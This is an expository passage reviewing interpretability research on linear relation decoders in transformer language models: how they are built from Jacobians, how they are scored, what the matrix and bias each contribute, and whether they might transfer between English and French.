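# Whether linear relation decoders for factual recall work across languages

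## How a language model recalls a fact about a named subject

A large language model predicts how a text continues, and it often completes factual statements correctly. After "The capital of France is" it gives "Paris". After the French "La capitale de la France est", a model trained on both languages also gives "Paris". Researchers divide such a fact into a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an object (Paris). The model gets from subject to object through a long and highly non-linear computation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, that for some relations a much simpler operation gives nearly the same result. They took the model's internal vector for the subject, multiplied it by one matrix and added one fixed vector, and the result usually pointed to the object the full model would have named. The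 matrix and the fixed vector together form a relation decoder. One decoder serves all the subjects of its relation, so a decoder for capitals that works on France should also work on Japan.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations with English prompts, and 48% of them had a decoder that recovered the right object for most subjects. Their result leaves open whether, in a model that handles several languages, a decoder for "capital of" built from English sentences would also work on French ones. If it did, that would be a sign that the model holds the relation once, in a form that both languages use. If it failed, the model might hold the relation separately for each language, or in a common form that the decoder cannot recover from French sentences.

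### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models used in much of this research, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name is usually split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". "Allemagne", the French name for Germany, may also take more than one token in a model whose vocabulary favours English.

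The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (28 of them in GPT-J). The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Each layer adds two things to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time.

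Each token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In "The capital of France is", the state at "France" can draw on "capital", but in "France's capital is" it cannot, because "capital" comes later. The French translation of the first prompt keeps the English word order, so comparing the two changes the language without changing whether the subject's token can draw on the relation. In many other language pairs, the word order differs.

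After the last layer, the model passes the hidden state of the final token ("is" in English, "est" in French) to the output layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The token with the highest probability is the prediction. When an answer needs several tokens, this step predicts only the first. Geva and colleagues, for example, count "Wash" as the prediction when the answer is Washington.

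### The three stages of recall

Geva and colleagues also gave the usual account of how a model gets from "France" to "Paris". They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 English prompts each, using only prompts that the model completed correctly, and disabled parts of the computation to see how the predictions changed. In their account, the early layers first add facts about France to the hidden state at "France", which is called enrichment. Information about the relation then moves to the last token. In the upper layers, attention at the last token extracts the object, "Paris", from the enriched state at "France".

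To observe enrichment, the researchers took the hidden state at the subject's last token after each layer and ran it through the output layer as if it were the final state. They counted how many of the 50 top-scoring tokens also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the network to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel" and "Stark". Cancelling the output of the early MLPs at that token lowered the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention lowered it by less than 30%. The measure is loose because it counts associations as well as facts. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, contains "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok". Even so, the drop after the MLPs are cancelled is hard to explain unless those layers supply much of what the model associates with the name.

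For the second stage, they blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which carry the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this drop came from earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about "capital of" before it receives any decisive information about France.

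Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured the delay in four newer models with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. For example, the last token's state from a prompt about the capital of Japan can be copied into a run on the capital of France. If the output changes to "Tokyo", the copied state already determined the answer. If the state comes instead from a prompt about the language of France and the output changes to "French", the state carried the relation. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, relation swaps began to work reliably at layer 6 and country swaps only at layer 18. Across the four models, the gap between the two was 10 to 16 layers.

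Agarwal also swapped the state at the country's own token. This changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers, but in only 2 to 4% in the late ones. Near the bottom of the network, replacing the state of "France" with that of "Japan" does much the same as typing a different country, and the remaining layers can still look up Tokyo. The early successes therefore show that the country's identity is present at that token, but not whether its capital is. The late failures are more informative, because by then the last token has already received the information needed for the answer.

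Extraction is the least uniform stage. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, Geva and colleagues found at least one layer where the attention output at the last token, read through the output layer, ranked the final answer first. The same was true of the MLP output in 31% of prompts. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average when the subject's state was read through the output layer. Something specific to the relation has to raise "Paris" above everything else the model associates with France. A relation decoder is an attempt to replace extraction and all later computation with one matrix and one vector.

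Later work has kept this general account but found that the details are more complicated. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's hidden state at a given layer, so that no later layer could change it, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, that layer was usually in the early to middle part of the network. The model needed several layers to get to that point, often with gaps between them, and for most facts a different set of layers could produce the same result. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in Qwen models the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLPs do. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge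 Recall in Large Language Models*, summarise further work in which several mechanisms each contribute to the answer.

None of this prevents a relation decoder from working, because the decoder needs a hidden state that already contains the fact, regardless of which layers or sublayers wrote it there. Researchers therefore read the subject state, which is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, generally in a middle layer.

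This account was based on English until *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) examined three multilingual models in English and ten other languages, though not French. Information about the subject reached the last token in the later layers, much as in GPT-2, and this pattern was fairly similar across languages. Extraction of the object varied more. In the two models built like GPT, MLPs extracted it in most languages, but attention did most of the extraction in English. A decoder estimated in English approximates extraction among other steps, so this difference is a reason to doubt that the decoder works in other languages, though not a conclusive one, because different components can compute the same function.

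### The question, and three claims about sharing

Unchanged transfer means applying a decoder estimated in one language to another language without refitting it. For example, a researcher could estimate a decoder for "capital" from only English sentences, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", and then run the model on "La capitale de l'Allemagne est". The researcher would take the hidden state at the last token of "Allemagne" in the layer the decoder was built for, apply the English matrix and vector, and send the result to the output layer to see whether "Berlin" ranks first. No published study appears to have run this test on a factual relation.

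Capitals are a favourable case for testing whether decoders work across languages. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) used English data to build decoders for OLMo-3-7B, a recent open model. The decoder for capitals matched the model's own prediction for 87.5% of countries, while the decoder for a person's father matched it for 7.5% of people. The figure for capitals may be slightly too high, because the dataset has only 24 countries and the researchers tuned the decoder's settings on the same countries they scored. It is still high enough that if the match rate fell sharply on French sentences, the explanation would have to involve the language. The decoder for fathers succeeds too rarely in English for a failure in French to show much.

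English and French spell "Berlin" the same way, so a correct result would show that the decoder found the right city, but not in which language. The capital of the United Kingdom avoids this problem because its name differs between the two. The French sentence would naturally end with "Londres", but a decoder built from English might return "London". That would count as success if the test is whether the decoder recovers the fact, but not if it must also reproduce the model's French output.

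The statement that a relation is "linear across languages" can mean three different things. The weakest claim, within-language fit, is that each language has its own decoder. One matrix and vector work on English sentences and another pair works on French sentences, but the two pairs need not be alike. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, provide evidence for this claim. They built and tested decoders in Llama-7b separately for eight languages, using two relations: the plural of a noun and the colour of a thing. Across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the decoders matched the model in 68% of cases for plurals and 70% for colours. Each decoder was tested only on its own language, so these scores don't show whether the languages share a map.

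Unchanged transfer tests the stronger claim that one map works for all languages. The English and French matrices can have different entries even if this claim is true, because subject states probably occupy only a small part of the space of possible vectors, and two matrices can give the same answers there while differing elsewhere. But the state of "Allemagne" must encode the capital along the directions that the English decoder uses.

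An intermediate possibility is that the maps match only after a change of coordinates. For example, if hidden states had just two coordinates, the first might distinguish one capital from another in English, and the second might do so in French. Each language would have a working linear decoder, but the English decoder would fail on French because it uses the wrong coordinate. Rotating the French states by ninety degrees would fix this. The required change may be simpler than a rotation. If the French states differ from the English ones by a roughly constant vector, a language offset, subtracting it would be enough. Aligned transfer means using a decoder after such a conversion. If the conversion is a matrix $R$, the test applies the English decoder to $R\,s_{\text{fr}}$ instead of the French subject state $s_{\text{fr}}$.

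Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, took small models, each trained on only one language, and learned a rotation for each layer that converts the English model's hidden states into another model's coordinates. They then copied the state of a country's name from the English model into the French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese model while that model was completing a sentence about a different country's capital. With the rotation, this patch raised the probability of the copied country's capital in 66 to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Patching within a single model, which sets the ceiling, did so in 76 to 98%. Without the rotation, the result was worse than chance, which is unsurprising because separate training does nothing to give models the same coordinates. The success of the rotated states is good evidence that facts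 about countries have a similar arrangement in each model, even though the coordinates differ. The measure is lenient, though, since a patch counts as a success if it raises the probability of the right capital, even if the model still gives another capital a higher one. The experiment did not test a relation decoder, because the receiving model extracted the capital from the copied state itself. It also does not show whether a single model trained on both English and French ends up with common coordinates.

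Unlike unchanged transfer, aligned transfer can make an English decoder appear to work on the countries used to fit the alignment, whatever the model has learned. The dataset that Rohweder and colleagues used has only 24 countries, far fewer than the number of coordinates in a hidden state, so an unrestricted matrix fitted to them could map almost any set of French states to almost any set of English ones. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing only rotations and reflections, which preserve the distances between states, and by fitting them on thousands of translated sentences instead of on the capital prompts.

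## How a linear relation decoder is built and scored

Hernandez and colleagues computed each decoder from the language model's response to small changes in the subject state, using eight examples of the relation. They did not train the decoders on pairs of countries and capitals. Most of their results come from GPT-J, and the steps below follow the decoder for capitals in that model.

### From eight prompts to one matrix

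The dataset lists 24 countries with their capitals. The researchers drew eight countries at random and made a prompt for each from a template such as "The capital of {} is", replacing the braces with the country's name. They put the other seven examples, with their answers, before each prompt. These demonstrations make GPT-J more likely to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" than with another plausible word.

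Running the model on the France prompt produces two vectors of interest. One is the subject state $s$ at the last token of "France" after a chosen layer, which for capitals was layer 3. The other is the final state $o$, the hidden state at the last token of the prompt after the last layer, from which the output layer makes its prediction. Everything the model does in between is a function of the subject state and the rest of the prompt, $c$:

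$$o = F(s, c)$$

The next step is to compute the Jacobian of $F$, a matrix of derivatives that describes how $o$ would change if $s$ changed a little and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which the $j$-th number of $o$ changes with the $k$-th number of $s$. For a model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, such as Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian has nearly 17 million entries.

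The Jacobian $J$ at France's state, $s_0$, describes only the immediate surroundings of that state. A first-order Taylor expansion extends it to other countries by treating the derivative as if it were the same everywhere:

$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_0, c) + J(s - s_0) = Js + \left[F(s_0, c) - Js_0\right]$$

The bracketed part does not contain $s$, so it is a fixed vector. A single prompt therefore already gives a matrix and an added vector. If each vector were a single number, this would be the tangent to a curve, with slope $J$ and the bracketed part as its intercept.

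A tangent taken at France may be a poor guide to Japan, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over the eight examples:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\right]$$

This gives the right map if $F$ is a linear map plus deviations, and both the deviations and their derivatives cancel out across subjects. Nothing guarantees that they do, so the researchers had to test each decoder on new subjects. For most relations, the results stopped improving after about five examples. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, built decoders for OLMo-7B from examples the model answered correctly, examples it answered incorrectly, and a mixture, and found no notable difference in quality.

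### What β and b contribute

In use, the decoder has one more term, a number $\beta$ that multiplies the matrix:

$$\text{decoder}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

Layer normalisation can make the Jacobian give the right direction of change but the wrong size. A transformer normalises hidden states before its components use them, and again before the output layer, by subtracting the mean of a vector's numbers and dividing by their spread. Doubling every number in a vector therefore leaves the normalised vector the same, whereas multiplying the doubled vector by a matrix would double the output.

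Hernandez and colleagues measured whether the predicted change is too large or too small, since that argument does not show which. They moved from one subject state to another and compared the actual change in the final state with the change that $W$ predicted. The actual change was about 4.2 times the predicted change for capitals and 2.5 times for the sport an athlete plays. They chose one $\beta$ for each model, 2.25 for GPT-J. Averaged over all relations, the decoders matched the model's prediction 43% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 59% with $\beta = 2.25$, and 52% with $\beta = 5$.

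Making the whole prediction longer would have no effect, because the output layer normalises it anyway. What $\beta$ changes is the weight of the part that depends on the subject against the part that does not. Rohweder and colleagues make this visible by writing the decoder as

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[F(s_i, c_i) + \beta J_i(s - s_i)\right]$$

The first term is the final state averaged over eight prompts about capitals, and is the same for every country. Averaging weakens what distinguishes Paris from Tokyo and keeps what the eight prompts have in common, for instance that the next word should be a city. The second term converts the difference between the new country and the examples into a change in the final state. When $\beta$ is too small, the first term dominates and the decoder gives much the same answer for every country.

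This version differs slightly from the 2023 formula because here $\beta$ also scales the Jacobians inside $b$. If all eight Jacobians equaled $W$, the 2023 formula would add a further constant, $(\beta - 1)W\bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average of the eight subject states. In both versions, the country affects the output only through $W$, while $b$ contains what the examples share, perhaps including the language of the prompts.

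Tests of $b$ alone are consistent with this. With $\beta$ set to zero, which leaves only $b$, the decoder matched GPT-J's prediction in 17% of cases on average, probably because some relations have one very common answer. Capitals have no common answer, and Rohweder and colleagues found that in OLMo-3-7B $b$ alone did not produce the capital of any of the 22 countries they tried. For relations between word forms, such as a noun and its plural, Xia and Kalita found that $W$ alone did nearly as well as the full decoder.

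### Faithfulness

The rate of matching used above is called faithfulness. Write $D(\cdot)_t$ for the score that the output layer gives to token $t$. The decoder is faithful for a subject if

$$\underset{t}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; D(\beta W s + b)_t = \underset{t}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; D(F(s, c))_t$$

Faithfulness is the share of test subjects for which the decoder's top token matches the full model's. Eight of the 24 countries were used to build the decoder, leaving 16 for testing, and GPT-J correctly named the capitals of all 16. Hernandez and colleagues repeated the procedure 24 times with different random draws. The average faithfulness for capitals was 88%, or about 14 of the 16 countries.

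A decoder can also score well while using little information about the subject. If a model gives the same answer for most subjects, a decoder that always returns that answer will usually match it. Merullo and colleagues prefer the causality score, described below, for this reason. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, measured the problem in four newer models, using maps fitted by regression instead of from Jacobians. Faithfulness averaged 53 to 56% over 28 relations, and always giving the most frequent answer would have scored about 20%. The problem hardly arises for capitals, since each country has its own.

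Matching the top token is also a weaker requirement than matching the model's probabilities. A decoder that gives "Paris" a probability of 40% can have the same top token as a model that gives it 99%. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained two linear classifiers to predict how Llama-3.1-8B would label the tense of a sentence, one on the model's top answers only and the other on its full probabilities. Both predicted the top answer about equally well, with scores of 0.94 and 0.95 out of 1. But the divergence from the model's probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.76 for the first classifier and 0.02 for the second.

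### The causality score

A decoder might match the model's answers by using information in the subject state that the model doesn't use. To rule this out, Hernandez and colleagues ran the decoder backwards to compute an edit to the subject state for France that should make GPT-J output "Tokyo". They then made the edit and checked the model's prediction.

Let $s$ and $o$ be the subject state and final state for France, and $s'$ and $o'$ those for Japan. If the decoder is accurate, then $o = \beta W s + b$ and $o' = \beta W s' + b$. Subtracting one from the other removes $b$:

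$$o' - o = \beta W(s' - s)$$

Solving for the difference between the subject states gives the edit, $\Delta s$. The exact solution contains a factor of $1/\beta$, which the researchers left out because larger edits worked better:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

They added $\Delta s$ to France's state at the chosen layer and ran the remaining layers. The edit succeeded if "Tokyo" was then the top prediction, and the causality score is the share of edits that succeeded.

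The symbol $W^{\dagger}$ stands for a low-rank pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse. Any matrix can be written as $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations (or reflections) and $\Sigma$ stretches or shrinks each direction by a factor called a singular value. Inverting the matrix means dividing by these factors. A direction that $W$ shrinks to a thousandth of its size contributes almost nothing to the prediction, but the inverse enlarges it a thousandfold, along with any noise in it. The pseudoinverse keeps only the $\rho$ largest singular values and discards the rest:

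$$W^{\dagger} = V_{\rho}\,\Sigma_{\rho}^{-1}\,U_{\rho}^{\top}$$

For capitals, the best $\rho$ was 68.

An edit of this kind can at best match the effect of replacing France's state with Japan's outright. The computed edits came close to that in the relations and layers that Hernandez and colleagues plotted. They also tried putting the final state for "Tokyo", or the output layer's vector for the word, directly at the position of "France". These replacements produced a different pattern of results, so the computed edits do more than write the answer into the prompt. The text after an edit also stayed fluent. After an edit changed Apple to Google, GPT-J continued "Siri was created by" with Google and went on to mention Google Maps.

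The causality score tests only $W$, because $b$ cancels out. This helps explain how the decoder for a country's currency could score 98% on causality in GPT-J but only 58% on faithfulness. If a decoder had a similar gap after being moved to another language, $b$ would be one of the first things to check.

### The original results

The 47 relations cover facts, common sense, word forms and social biases, such as the gender that a model associates with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues counted 48% of relations as successes, apparently using a cut-off of 60% faithfulness. Of the 46 relations whose scores they list, 22 reach 60% and another nine lie between 50% and 60%, so a 50% cut-off would include about two thirds.

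Linear decoders failed almost completely on some relations. For the chief executive of a company, none of the linear methods tested scored above 6%, although GPT-J named dozens of chief executives correctly. Changing the layer or the examples did not help. Most of the worst cases have the names of people or companies as answers, though a low score may also come from the way the decoder was estimated. Valer and colleagues tried the Jacobian method on properties of whole sentences in two newer models. It came close to their trained classifier at identifying whether a sentence is true, but missed patterns in tense and language that the classifier found. The classifier had the advantage of thousands of training sentences and a short list of answers to choose from, while the Jacobian method had five examples and a different prompt. Still, the comparison shows that a weak Jacobian decoder is not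 proof that a relation is non-linear.

Faithfulness and causality had a correlation of 0.84 across relations in GPT-J, and nearly the same in GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, so relations that the decoder predicts well tend to be ones where its edits work. The figure is somewhat high because the researchers picked the $\beta$ that made the two scores agree most closely, and the layer and rank that gave the best causality. The correlation was 0.58 with $\beta = 1$, and 0.74 when they picked the layer and rank for faithfulness instead.

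Hernandez and colleagues also compared their method with four simpler ones:

- **Identity:** send the subject state straight to the output layer.
- **Translation:** add one fixed vector to the subject state, with no matrix.
- **Regression:** fit a matrix and vector to the subject states and final states of eight examples.
- **Raw embedding:** apply the Jacobian method to the subject's token vector before the first layer.

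The Jacobian decoder was the most faithful in every category of relation. The poor result for raw embeddings suggests that the decoder relies on enrichment in the early layers and not only on which word the subject is. The failure of translation means that a capital does not sit at a constant distance and direction from its country. The regression result is less informative because eight pairs of vectors cannot determine a matrix with millions of entries, whereas each Jacobian supplies a full matrix of derivatives. With more examples, the regression maps of Lu and colleagues were not far below the 59% average faithfulness in GPT-J, although that work used other models and fewer relations.

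The decoder's faithfulness depended heavily on which layer the subject state came from. For the sport an athlete plays, the decoder worked on GPT-J's subject states from layer 7 to layer 17, after which faithfulness collapsed. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the late layers replace facts about the subject with information for predicting the next word. In support, they used prompts that left out the relation, listing only names and sports ("LeBron James basketball") and ending with "Lionel Messi", so that the next word was the sport itself. With these prompts, faithfulness kept rising in the late layers.

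A simpler possible explanation is that, by the late layers of an ordinary prompt, the model has already copied the relevant subject information to the last token, so changing the subject state there has little effect on the answer for the Jacobian to measure. When the prompt ends with "Lionel Messi", the subject's last token is also the prompt's last token, so the model predicts the answer directly from its state. Under either explanation, a decoder built from too late a layer will fail in any language.

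Rewording the prompt mattered less. Four English wordings of the prompt about capitals, one of them a question, gave faithfulness between 84 and 87%. But each wording had its own decoder, so this does not show that a decoder built from one wording works on another. In a test that came closer to showing this, the researchers applied decoders built from full prompts to subject states from prompts that contained only the subject's name, and the results were similar.

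### The replication on OLMo-3-7B

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurements in 2026 for the 28 relations whose subjects are named things, such as people, countries and companies. In the table below, the GPT-J scores come from Hernandez and colleagues and the OLMo-3-7B scores from Rohweder and colleagues.

| Relation | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
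| Country to largest city | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% | 87.5% |
| Country to language | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Athlete to sport | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| Country to currency | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| Landmark to country | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| Company to headquarters | 21% | 49% | 54% |
| Person to father | 7% | 28% | 7.5% |
| Company to chief executive | 6% | 31% | 5% |

The highest- and lowest-scoring relations are much the same in both models, so the pattern is probably not specific to GPT-J. Several relations in the middle score much higher in OLMo-3-7B. This may be partly because Rohweder and colleagues picked the layer and $\beta$ that gave the best faithfulness for each relation, while the GPT-J scores use one $\beta$ throughout and the layer that was best for causality.

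The figure for capitals rests on fewer than ten test countries, so a single country changes it by more than ten percentage points. The same researchers got a lower result in a larger test, which used one layer and one value of $\beta$ throughout. It covered 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and OLMo-3-7B itself named all 22 capitals correctly. The decoder got 12 of them right. It succeeded on seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but only five of the 13 new ones, which appear less often in text. Some errors repeated the country's name, as with Kazakhstan and Vietnam. Others gave a well-known city connected to the country, such as Geneva for Switzerland and Paris for Morocco. An English decoder may therefore fail quite often on less familiar countries, even with English prompts.

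### First tokens and known facts

Both scores use only the first token of the answer, so different answers can count as the same. In GPT-J, only about 40% of the names of mothers and fathers in the dataset have a unique first token. Universities overlap less often, but Rohweder and colleagues point out that 29 of the 69 in the dataset begin with the word "University". OLMo-3-7B predicted that word for 54 of 91 people, so a decoder that always returned it would be faithful about 59% of the time, the same score as the actual decoder.

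Tokenization can also produce misleading perfect scores. OLMo-3-7B splits a year such as 1743 into a space, "174" and "3". The decoders for presidents' birth years and election years at first scored 100% because both the decoder and the model predicted the space. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

This rarely affects capitals, since all those in the original dataset begin with different tokens in the three models that Hernandez and colleagues used. The later test of 22 countries had a few problems. The expected answer for India began with "New", so "Delhi" counted as wrong, while for Palau the single letter "N" would have counted as Ngerulmud. The tokenizer may split the same names differently in another language, which could change the scores even if the decoder works equally well.

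Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model already got right, which for GPT-J were 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples. This restriction makes sense if the aim is to approximate how a model recalls facts, but a faithfulness of 88% then applies only to facts the model already got right. In a comparison between languages, the restriction could also leave a different set of countries for each language.

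Limiting the test to facts the model recalls correctly also leaves out facts that are present in the subject state but do not reach the output. Hernandez and colleagues showed that such cases exist by giving GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence a third time. Over 11,891 of these prompts, GPT-J gave the true answer in 2% of cases, while decoders applied to the last mention of the subject ranked it first in 54%. A model that gives the wrong capital in French may therefore still hold the right one in its state for the country.

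## What the decoders read, and why they work for some relations only

The decoder for capitals usually gives "Berlin" for Germany, but a map that returned the city most strongly associated with each country would give many of the same answers. The decoder's correct answers therefore don't show that it captures the relation "capital of". Likewise, if an English decoder gave "Berlin" for "Allemagne", English and French might share a representation of capitals, or only an association between Germany and Berlin.

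### Applying each decoder to other relations

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, examined how specific the decoders are by applying each one to the subjects of every other relation. For example, a decoder built to name the country of a landmark can also be applied to foods, to see whether it names their countries of origin. This procedure, called cross-evaluation, fills a table with the scores

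$$F_{jl} = \text{share of relation } l\text{'s subjects for which decoder } j \text{ gives the correct object}$$

The table's diagonal shows each decoder's score on its own relation. If every decoder captured exactly one relation, the off-diagonal scores would be close to zero. Christ and colleagues compared the decoders' output with the correct answer, not with the model's own prediction, so their scores are not directly comparable with the faithfulness scores of Hernandez and colleagues.

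The first tests used the 47 original relations in GPT-J. Most decoders did best on their own relation and poorly on the others, but a few scored above 0.7 on another relation. Some of this overlap comes from spelling. The decoder for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because an adjective and its superlative often begin with the same token.

Most of the original relations concern different things, so Christ and colleagues assembled a larger set of 79, with groups that share a property such as country, gender or colour. The scores in the new table formed blocks. Decoders that name a country often worked on each other's subjects, whether these were landmarks, cities or personal names, while scores between unrelated blocks were zero. Similar blocks appeared for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. The researchers concluded that the decoders mostly extract broad properties,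 such as "country of X", rather than specific relations.

Some blocks are better evidence for this than others. The country block is fairly convincing because there are many countries to choose from. Three relations about gender scored around 0.65 on one another, but they have only two possible answers, so a decoder could get about half of them right by always giving the same one. Another block contains relations such as a theorem and the mathematician it is named after, where the answer is often part of the subject's name and the decoder only has to copy it.

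### Compressing 47 decoders into one small network

The 47 decoder matrices for GPT-J have about 788 million entries in total. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, a structure in which the decoders share most of their parameters. In its simpler version, the matrix for relation $r$ is

$$W_r = A\left(\sum_k c_{rk}\,T_k\right)B$$

The matrix $B$ reduces the subject state to a few coordinates, a weighted mixture of small matrices $T_k$ transforms them, and $A$ expands the result back to the size of a hidden state. All relations share $A$, $B$ and the $T_k$, and differ only in the weights $c_{rk}$, which the network computes from a vector representing the relation. With 50 coordinates on each side and eight small matrices, the whole network has about 460,000 parameters.

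Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than both the 47 Jacobian decoders, which averaged 0.41, and matrices that the researchers had compressed one at a time. The comparison with the Jacobian decoders favours the networks, because Christ and colleagues trained the networks on the correct answers for the whole dataset, while each Jacobian decoder came from eight examples. On subjects left out of training, the network had a modest advantage over always giving the most common answer, averaging 0.42 over the 79 relations compared with 0.30.

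The compression alone does not show that decoders read broad properties. The 47 original relations compressed well despite overlapping little in meaning, so their decoders must share some other structure. A more direct test was whether the network could produce a decoder for a relation missing from its training data. It did so only when the training data contained a relation so similar that the two decoders were practically interchangeable, as expected if the network had learned a set of broad properties and used the nearest one.

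### Cases that do not fit

Arithmetic gave a very different result. Christ and colleagues made 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", and trained a network on three quarters of them. Its decoders for the remaining quarter were right 96% of the time. "Plus 6" and "plus 7" apply to the same subjects and have the same kind of answer, so a decoder that extracted only a broad property could not tell them apart. The network was trained on the correct answers, so its decoders show that a linear map can capture a precise relation, but they don't show how GPT-J adds.

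The gender relations pose a different problem for the property reading. The researchers expected them to form one block, but they formed two. One block contained relations about the names of people, such as actors and athletes, and the other contained relations about roles, such as occupations and university degrees. If a decoder extracted gender in general, it should have worked on both blocks. The subject states of names and roles seem to encode gender differently, so that each decoder works with only one encoding. The states of "Germany" and "Allemagne" could differ in the same way.

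The relations concerning age did not share decoders at all, but their answers are of different kinds. One relation maps an adult animal to its young, and another maps an occupation to "young" or "old". Overlap between decoders may therefore depend more on whether the relations have the same kind of answer than on whether they share a theme.

### What the matrix and the added vector each contribute

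The most informative comparison is between relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer, such as a country's capital and its largest city. Rohweder and colleagues used the 22 countries described earlier, for which the two cities differ and OLMo-3-7B names both correctly. They combined the added vector $b$ from one decoder with the matrix $W$ from the other. They did the same for the sport and playing position of 24 athletes.

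The table gives the number of correct answers for each source of $W$, while $b$ always comes from the relation named at the top. The neutral prompt was "{} is known for".

| Source of $W$ | Capital (of 22) | Largest city (of 22) | Position (of 24) | Sport (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation | 12 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| Paired relation | 12 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| Neutral prompt | 7 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
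| Prompt about currency | 6 | 5 | – | – |
| None ($b$ alone) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

With the matrix for largest cities, the decoder still produced 12 capitals. The choice between capital and largest city must therefore depend largely on $b$, even though $b$ is the same for every country and does not yield a capital by itself. This is possible because the output layer scores the sum of the matrix's output and $b$. For Australia, $W$ might raise the scores of both Canberra and Sydney, while the $b$ for capitals might raise the scores of Canberra, Ottawa, Ankara and other capitals. Canberra would then have the highest total.

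The matrix is not completely general, however. With a matrix from a prompt about currency, the decoder named only six capitals. $W$ seems to depend on the broad kind of answer, such as a city, while $b$ accounts for much of the finer distinction. The evidence is limited to two pairs of relations, and Rohweder and colleagues chose $\beta$ partly by looking at an earlier version of the same test. But the result hardly depended on which countries they used to compute $b$. Over 500 random choices, the decoder averaged 10.7 capitals with its own matrix and 9.7 with the other.

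*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes something similar inside the full model. The paper studies attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. Some heads read from the subject and add its attributes regardless of the question. In a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one of these heads still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads read from the words for the relation and raise many answers of the right kind. In prompts about capitals, they raise much the same cities whatever the country. Some heads do both, and the MLPs also raise answers of the right kind. Any single contribution may favour a wrong answer, but all of them raise the correct one. The paper also reports preliminary signs that the separation is less clean in larger models.

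*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* also suggests that much of the information about the relation comes from outside the subject. It used linear classifiers to identify which of five relations a model was recalling. They were about 90% accurate using each attention head's contribution at the last token, but only 60 to 65% accurate using the part of that contribution that came from the subject.

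If the relation's words supply answers of the right kind, a model might produce a plausible answer even for a subject that does not exist. Lu and colleagues asked four models about invented subjects, such as the country of "Tedoso Hall". The models made up an answer instead of declining more often when the relation was more linear for real subjects, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For real subjects, wrong answers were also more often of the right type when the relation was more linear. Both results fit an additive account but do not establish it, because some relations have a few common answers that are easy to guess.

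Because $W$ and $b$ have different roles, testing whether $W$ transfers between languages can show only part of what the languages share. If the English $W$ worked on French subject states, the two languages would share associations between countries and cities. Whether they also share the distinction between a capital and any other city would depend largely on $b$.

### How one vector can hold many attributes

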